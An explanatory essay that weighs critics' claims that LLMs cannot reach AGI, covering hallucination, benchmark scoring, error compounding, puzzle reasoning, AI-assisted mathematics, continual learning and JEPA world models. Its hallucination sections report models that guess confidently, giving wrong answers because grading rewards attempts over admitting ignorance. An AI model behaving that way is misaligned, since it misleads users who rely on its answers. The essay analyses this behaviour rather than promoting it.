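Since "I don't know" always scores zero, a model should answer only when the expected score for answering is positive. At 80% confidence, for example, it should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but say "I don't know" if the penalty is 9.

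Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that a decent answer containing a hallucination may still score higher than an honest refusal. RL on checkable problems can create the same incentive to guess. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, training favours any guess that has a chance of being right.

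Training that rewards attempts may also explain one of the critics' better pieces of evidence. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *Nature* to show that incorrect answers become more likely as models grow more complex. In that study, Zhou and colleagues found that earlier models often avoided hard questions, while larger and more heavily trained ones tended to answer them, often wrongly. We would expect this from such training, and it doesn't show that larger models know less.

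If grading is a large part of the cause, better grading should help, and some testers have started to change theirs. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that evaluates AI models, also objected that existing tests push models and developers to attempt every question when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the firm's main ranking and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Under those weights, if a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest, an extra guess raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 56%. Developers who care about the ranking now have a reason to train models to decline when they are unsure.

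### The proof that every model must err

A second theoretical result seems much worse for LLMs. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and a fixed set of correct answers, and proves that for every LLM there is some set of correct answers it fails to match.

The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All LLMs can be put in a numbered list, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and so can all possible questions. The proof then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question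 wrong. With a small change to the construction, every model makes infinitely many mistakes. Larger models and longer training runs are already in the list, so scaling cannot prevent these mistakes.

But the theorem applies to every other kind of AI too. The proof assumes only that a computer can calculate the model's answers, so its list could also include world models, simulated brains or robot control software. If the theorem ruled out AGI from LLMs, it would rule out AGI from every alternative that runs on a computer. It would even apply to people, if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one research path over another.

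The theorem also has little to do with the false statements that people complain about. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, whereas an AI only has to be right about the actual world. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate about our world, although it would in an imaginary one where 3 + 8 was not 11. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that their theorem doesn't apply when a system receives outside knowledge, for example from a database, and that it doesn't explain mistakes on problems a model is able to solve.

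Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A model that failed only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, but only six in the first million questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines that the inevitability results can't explain the problems LLMs have in practice.

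Xu and colleagues give examples of tasks that real systems can't do. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two letters. At 60 letters there are more than a billion billion strings, too many for any practical computer to list. A sensible system of any design would report that the list is too long instead of starting it.

### Do models have any signal of what they know?

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can test the claim that LLMs have no mechanism for telling facts from inventions. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs) helped predict whether its answers were accurate. Asking the model how confident it was also helped. So did asking the same question several times, because invented answers tend to vary, as the three birthdays did. Repeated questioning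 can't catch a falsehood that the model learned from its training text and gives consistently.

The pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning its confidence in an answer was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was correct. It was less well calibrated after RL, which suggests that later training can weaken this signal.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal features that made the model decline to answer by default, and others that responded to familiar names and switched this default off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model said that he played chess. They suggested that natural hallucinations can arise in a similar way, when a name is familiar enough to activate these features but the model has little other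 information about the person. Their method captures only part of what happens inside a model, and Haiku was a small model that newer ones have surpassed. Still, the finding counts against the strong form of the critics' claim, because training produced a rough signal of what the model knows even though, as Hannas and colleagues say, no engineer designed a separate store for facts.

An LLM also doesn't have to rely on its own memory. In studies that Kalai and colleagues cite, search and retrieval reduced hallucinations by putting relevant documents into the context window. Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a complete solution, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Search also may not prevent calculation errors, such as miscounting letters. In one study they cite, training the missing facts into a finished model at first lowered the hallucination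 rate but later raised it.

### How often do current models guess?

Leading models had very different hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis's results for autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November. The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, got six wrong and declined four would have a rate of 60%. Another that got 30 right, got 14 wrong and declined 56 would have a rate of only 20%, even though it made more than twice as many false statements.

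The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives a fuller picture of three leading models (all numbers are approximate):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
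| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about seven fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5, and about 13 fewer wrong ones. Keeping its hallucination rate low may therefore have lost it some correct answers, but not many. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, but someone who only wants ideas to check might reasonably prefer either Claude model. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate looks less impressive given its net score, which was no higher than 46. With that score, it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. These figures don't show whether it was too cautious or knew less.

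Comparing different companies' models mixes up caution with knowledge, so successive models from one company are a better guide. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the rate by 38 percentage points compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy fell by only one point, from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51%, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

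The rise in scores is hard to reconcile with claims of a dead end. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). A year later the best score was 54, on harder questions. The Decoder also notes that accuracy tends to rise with model size. Scaling therefore seems to give models more knowledge, while the large differences in guessing between leading models probably result more from how developers train them.

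A company's own figure can be very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, then within hours changed it to 2% and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected its launch figures to give its best estimate of the models' performance. Both the 2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% could be right, because a test can use easier questions or calculate the rate as a share of all answers instead of only the failures. A hallucination rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

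### A barrier to AGI, a reliability cost or a training choice?

How often an LLM guesses on questions it can't answer seems to depend mostly on how its developers choose to train it. If the cause were built into LLMs, it would be hard to explain why one leading LLM guesses on 11% of such questions and another on 59%. It is unclear why OpenAI's rate was still so high more than a year after its own researchers had blamed guessing on how tests are scored. Perhaps users and most rankings still reward confident answers, or perhaps teaching a model to decline without making it less useful is harder than the scoring formula suggests.

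Hallucination is still a serious reliability problem. About 7% of the answers that Gemini 4 Carbon did give on AA-Omniscience were wrong. If a report relied on 20 facts of that difficulty, each with an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 were right would be only about 23%. The test uses difficult questions and measures what models can recall, so a system with web search should do much better on ordinary work. But people will have to keep checking agents' important work until error rates fall much further.

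None of this makes hallucination a barrier to AGI. A well-educated adult would also fail most of the AA-Omniscience questions, and we expect such a person to admit ignorance or look the answer up, not to know everything. Neither of the two main proofs supports the claim by advocates of embodied AI that systems that learn in the physical world hallucinate less.

Hallucination is evidence against the scaling-only reading, because next-token training rewards a model for matching its training text rather than for admitting what it doesn't know. There will also probably always be more rare facts to learn. Hallucination is much weaker evidence against the extended reading, which allows developers to add search and RL that penalises wrong answers.

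## Which other limits do critics see, and have they held?

Hallucination is one of several weaknesses that critics trace to the basic design of LLMs. They also argue that text contains too little information about the world, that small errors ruin long answers, that LLMs only recombine what they have seen, and that they can't learn from experience. Most of these arguments date from 2025 or earlier, so results from 2026 are a good test of them.

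### Is text too thin a source?

Yann LeCun argues that text can't teach a model how the world works, and he usually supports this by comparing an LLM's training data with what a small child sees. An LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 6 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the child's optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, vision alone has supplied about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, nearly twice as much.

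An earlier version of LeCun's comparison gave the child 50 times as much data as the LLM. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the LLM gets 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, and the child has two million nerve fibres that each carry ten bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second in total. He repeated that rate two months later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* notes that other estimates of the rate are ten times lower, and that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower still. More recently, according to The Next Web, he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as all the text on the internet. The ratio fell mostly because of the lower figure for the optic nerves.

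| How to count | The LLM's text | Four years of vision | Child's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's slides, January 2024 | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 58 times as much |
| 3 bytes per token, 2 megabytes a second | 6 × 10^13 bytes | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes | About twice as much |
| A second of video as 30 tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 1.7 billion tokens | About 12,000 times less |

The last row uses a rough guess from *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that a second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. The answer changes so much because bytes don't measure useful information. A screen of random static takes up as many raw bytes as a film but contains nothing to learn. People also seem to use very little of what their eyes send them. Estimates put the speed of human thought and action at around 10 bits a second, less than a millionth of even the lower figure for the optic nerves.

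LeCun accepts that video is repetitive, but *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records his reply that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, as LLMs do with text. LeCun has a point, because a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise and leaves a model no patterns to predict. But if patterns matter more than volume, the argument depends on whether text contains the patterns a model needs, which can't be determined by counting bytes.

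Fridman put a similar objection to LeCun. He argued that people joke about dropped cups, and that from enough jokes a model could work out that cups fall and break. LeCun replied that people don't write down what everybody knows, and that babies learn most of it by watching. He had given a testable example in an earlier interview, in 2022. If someone pushes a table, the objects on it move too. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this, because no text explained it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were giving the right answer when asked what happens to the objects. His example was on the internet by then, but models can also handle variations on it that nobody has published.

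People born blind also complicate the comparison, since they receive none of the visual data and still develop normal intelligence. LeCun told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision. If he is right, the claim that people need rich sensory data of some kind could still hold, but we still wouldn't know how much they need.

LeCun's best evidence comes from the physical world. He points out that no robot can do a household's chores and no car can drive itself everywhere a person can. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, but Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that California barred them from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure.

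So text turned out to contain much more about the physical world than LeCun expected, though perhaps not enough to run a robot. If it isn't enough, that is a problem for the scaling-only reading when the training data is only text. The extended reading allows images and video, which developers now feed to their leading models. In 2024 LeCun dismissed such additions as "hacks", partly because the models of the time did not train on video. He would rather train a model to predict abstract features of a scene, and his company is working on this.

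### Do small errors ruin long answers?

LeCun's slides also contain his best-known argument, under the words "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

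P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The same formula applies to larger steps, such as lines of a proof. If e is 0.01, an answer with 100 steps has a 37% chance of being correct. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%. The slides describe this problem as unfixable without a major redesign.

The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. LeCun told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption", and PPC Land quotes New York University seminar slides that state the assumption beside the formula. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula also assumes that no error can be repaired.

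Both assumptions fail when a model can check its work. A coding agent that gets an error message is likely to correct the faulty line next, so a mistake makes a repair more likely, which independence rules out. The table shows what happens if a model makes errors on 1% of steps but finds and fixes 95% of them before they do any damage:

| Steps | Chance of success without checking | Chance of success with checking |
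|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

Checking helps a lot, but the chance of success still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, because the model misses a fixed share of its errors. To keep going indefinitely, a system has to check more carefully on longer tasks. Engineers already do this in computer memory and communications, where single bits are often lost.

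Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did it with LLMs on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks it takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate LLM call that saw only what it needed for that move. They sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other, and threw out badly formatted or otherwise suspicious answers, which were more likely to be wrong. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

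p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, a wrong move wins about once in a million steps, which would give a 34% chance of finishing all 20 disks without a mistake. A lead of four raises the chance to 99% and requires little more than four samples per move. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models with no special training in reasoning.

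The result disproves the idea that errors must overwhelm any system built from LLMs, although ordinary software counted the votes and passed the results along. It also depended on people first dividing the task into tiny steps, each with one correct answer that the model usually found. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Voting would also be hard to use for writing a business plan, where nobody can list the steps in advance and two good answers rarely match.

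Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question whether every token matters equally. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens can ruin an answer, and each has a 1% error rate, a 1,000-token answer has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token can ruin it. But if the share stays at 9%, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the share of critical tokens must shrink as answers get longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues suggest but have not measured. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's evidence and have not fitted it to data.

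Errors can also make later errors more likely, because a mistake stays in the context window and the model builds on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models the error rate at step t as q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the error rate with a clean context and c measures how much earlier errors raise it. If q is 0.1% and c is 1%, the error rate nearly triples by step 100 and reaches about 2% by step 300. These values are illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to a real model. The effect would explain why starting a fresh session sometimes helps an agent that has gone wrong recover.

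The prediction that accumulating errors would ruin long outputs has failed in practice. If any wrong token would ruin a 100,000-token piece of work, a model would need an error rate of about one in 144,000 tokens to succeed half the time. LLMs now complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, so either their error rates have become tiny, they correct many of their mistakes, or most mistakes don't matter. Probably all three are partly true.

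In a related criticism, LeCun told Fridman that an LLM can't devote more computation to harder questions, because it does a fixed amount for each token. But he also said that the total grows with the length of the answer, and reasoning models do more computation by writing more before they answer. He expected systems that plan their answers to have a very different design from LLMs. OpenAI released o1 six months later, and it was still an autoregressive LLM.

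### Do models only recombine what they have seen?

Some critics think that LLMs succeed by matching problems to patterns in their training data, and fail when a problem is truly new. The most famous test of this is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025 (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They avoided standard maths benchmarks because models may have seen the answers. Instead, they used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi, and simulators checked every move. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens.

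On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this failure began at about seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not improve the models' results. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

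*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written with a lot of help from Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable versions. Lawsen also objected that models sometimes cut long lists of moves short on purpose. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models did very well, though he acknowledged running too few trials for firm conclusions.

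Apple's revised paper drops the impossible puzzles but keeps its conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues reply that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and that they made their first mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi long before running out of space. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40. The researchers also reject the programming test, because standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data and because using a tool well doesn't require understanding.

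In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for each side. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which ruled out answer length as the cause, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often got stuck moving disks back and forth. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the model reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, versions that have very few solutions.

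Occasional wrong moves could explain much of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is consistent with an error rate of about 0.7% per move. The same rate would give 43% success with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This would also explain why giving the model the algorithm didn't help, since the errors would come from carrying out the method, not from failing to find it.

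*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its test, models received an explicit algorithm and disks labelled in random order, so that memorised solutions would be useless. Accuracy fell along the curve expected from an accumulation of small random errors. But a constant error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Apple's experiments are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason.

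François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the first version. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025, and leading models scored in the low single digits. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85% on that version.

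The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Developers have since replaced those models, so the launch scores are a poor guide to how models perform in December 2026. Models caught up on the first two versions and will probably catch up on this one too. But Chollet could reply that he had to change the format to find the weakness, and that a generally intelligent system would not need a new round of training for each new format.

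Mathematics is a much harder test of originality, and the critics have done badly on it. In 2024 LeCun's slides listed reasoning, planning and maths among the things that autoregressive LLMs were not good for, along with using tools such as calculators. In a later debate with LeCun, according to The Decoder, the Google researcher Adam Brown pointed out that models could solve olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. An olympiad problem at least has a known solution. In 2026 AI began to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades:

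- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*
- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture gave a simple condition under which one set of polynomial formulas could always be reversed by another. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.
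- In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. One consequence concerns dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard algorithm always gets at least about 88% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing anything better is now known to be NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists unless P = NP. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.
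- In November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI.

A more systematic count points the same way as the list of famous successes, which could be misleading on its own. In December djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which does not support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples.

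Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. Critics could still call this recombination, since every proof builds on earlier ideas. But by that standard most of the best human mathematics is also recombination, and the claim no longer identifies a limit of LLMs.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, grants that LLMs refute old conjectures and solve open problems, but thinks that theorems and proofs were always a by-product of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. That may be right about why people should do mathematics, but it isn't an argument that machines can't do it.

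People chose these problems, so the results are weaker evidence about whether AI can find good new questions. Proofs are also easy to check, and METR's tests on designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments showed that models can still do badly where checking is hard. So LLMs may need a lot of practice, with reliable feedback, before they are good at an unfamiliar kind of task, but it is no longer plausible that they can't produce anything new.

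### Can models learn from experience?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong kind of data. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal predicts what will happen and then finds out whether it was right. In his view, an LLM in conversation has no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens next can show it that it was wrong.

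Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's own 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But Sutton told Patel that the same lesson may apply against LLMs, because they depend on human text and systems that learn from experience could overtake them.

Sutton and David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, described the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of people's opinions of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then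 generated 100 million more through RL, using a proof checker to identify valid attempts.

AlphaProof supports their case less clearly than it seems to, because it was built on a pretrained language model. It also got feedback almost immediately, whereas the results of a health assistant's advice might take months to appear, and no one could ever be sure that the advice caused them. Developers have already adopted much of the proposal by training LLMs with RL on checkable tasks, but they mostly haven't let models keep learning after release.

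One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new, because the same parameters store both. For example, a model with two parameters, a and b, might compute a·x + b·y. It has learned to give 2 for x = 1 and y = 1, using a = 1 and b = 1. It is then trained only on a new example, in which x = 1 and y = 0 should give 0. This training lowers a to 0 but leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by zero. The model now gets the new example right but gives 1 for the old one. Setting a = 0 and b = 2 would satisfy both, but training finds that solution only if the old example is still in the data.

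Developers can keep a model from forgetting by mixing old data with the new, but repeating a large part of training for every lesson would be very expensive. Millions of people also share the same model, so anything it learned from one company's files might leak to another. Developers would also have to repeat their safety tests as the model changed.

The other obstacle is sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. By a rough upper estimate, a keen reader has come across about 400 million words by the age of 20. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed about 15 trillion words, nearly 40,000 times as many. Some people come across only about 30 million words by that age and can still learn a new board game from a short explanation. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn through their senses and inherit brains shaped by evolution. A company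 also pays for training only once and can then copy the model millions of times. Poor sample efficiency therefore matters most for subjects with few examples, such as one firm's unwritten habits.

LLMs can learn quickly from their context window, for example by picking up an invented word from a single definition. But they lose this knowledge when the text leaves the window, and saved notes only partly make up for that. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferred format, but less well for skills, just as rereading notes from violin lessons doesn't teach someone to play. Because GPT-5 doesn't retain what it learns from context, it scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

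In 2025 and 2026, researchers made some progress on changing the parameters themselves. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots that the model used much more for new facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11% with this method, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the new facts, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

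*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own study notes on passages of text and then train on them. The model later answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

RL seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that when the two methods taught a new task equally well, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. This is probably because RL reinforces answers the model already sometimes gives, so its parameters have to change less. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Shenfeld and others tried to get the same benefit from demonstrations. One copy of the model is given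 an expert's example and guides a second copy that isn't. A single model trained this way learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and taught them only a few lessons or skills, so they don't show that a model could learn on the job for a year. But they are evidence against the idea that the design of LLMs prevents them from learning continually. If such methods work at scale, continual learning would fit the extended reading, because the result would still be an LLM.

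Models that can't learn on the job have become much better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

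The rise counts against several of the critics' arguments, because many of the projects require images, video or 3D designs, and a typical one takes a professional more than a day, which gives errors time to accumulate. Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly six projects in ten, so a client couldn't safely leave the work to it.

The index is less useful for testing Sutton's argument. A freelancer gets a written brief and the necessary files, delivers the work and leaves, so they have little to learn on the job. An employee spends months finding out which colleagues to ask, what the boss really wants and which mistakes the company has already made. A fairer test would give an agent 50 related projects for the same client, with feedback after each one, and measure whether the last 10 were better than the first 10.

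## How do world models and embodied AI differ from language models?

LeCun's alternative to LLMs is a world model that learns mainly from video. Other researchers want embodied AI, which acts through a body such as a robot or a car and senses the results. The two are often combined, because a robot can use a world model to choose its actions, but neither requires the other. Some world models only generate scenes for people to explore, and many robots run on models that began as LLMs.

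### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, much like the vector an LLM uses for a token. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta trained on video. The training software hides patches of a clip. An encoder network turns the visible patches into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the embeddings of the hidden patches. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to supply the correct embeddings. The loss is the difference between the guesses and the correct embeddings.

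An agent needs to predict what its actions will do, so its JEPA predicts the next moment instead of the hidden patches. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a compact form of the loss, which in simplified notation is:

loss = ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is what the camera sees now, a is the action, and o′ is what the camera sees afterwards. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the real one. If an encoder described each scene with two numbers, and the predictor gave (3, 5) when the real encoding was (3, 4), this term would be 1.

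With that term alone, the encoder could give every scene the encoding (0, 0), the predictor could always predict (0, 0), and the loss would be zero although the model had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LLMs don't have this problem, because their targets are real tokens that the model can't change. The second term, R, penalises encodings that are too alike, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In a recent method called SIGReg, R pushes the encodings towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, which identical encodings can't have. V-JEPA 2 instead relies on its slow copy of the encoder. The copy's parameters are a running average of the encoder's, and training can't adjust them directly. This works in practice, although the loss itself doesn't rule out collapse.

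Generative world models predict pictures. Proponents of JEPA argue that much of a picture is unpredictable and doesn't matter. A pixel model has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, as Assran and colleagues point out, while a JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves and keep the path of a moving object. But people can't watch a JEPA's predictions without an extra model to turn them into pictures, whereas a generative model's output can entertain people or train other systems.

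JEPA also handles uncertainty less naturally than an LLM, which can split its probability between several next tokens. A standard JEPA predicts only one encoding. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between the two outcomes and matches neither. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes a version that predicts a range of outcomes, but researchers have tested it only in theory and toy experiments.

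### Choosing an action by imagining the results

A robot using V-JEPA 2 plans from a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate, so nobody has to define a reward or demonstrate the task. The encoder processes the picture, and the software then draws hundreds of random actions or action sequences. For each one, the predictor estimates the encoding of the resulting scene, and the software measures how far this is from the encoding of the goal. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

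Assran and colleagues compared this with planning in Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, which *From Generation to Simulation* describes as a 15-fold advantage. V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many candidate actions, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. This is partly because Cosmos is larger, with 7 billion parameters to the 300 million in V-JEPA 2's predictor. The robot never placed an object successfully with Cosmos. Predicting pixels takes so much computation that Cosmos could consider few candidates, and this may explain the failures more than the quality of its predictions does.

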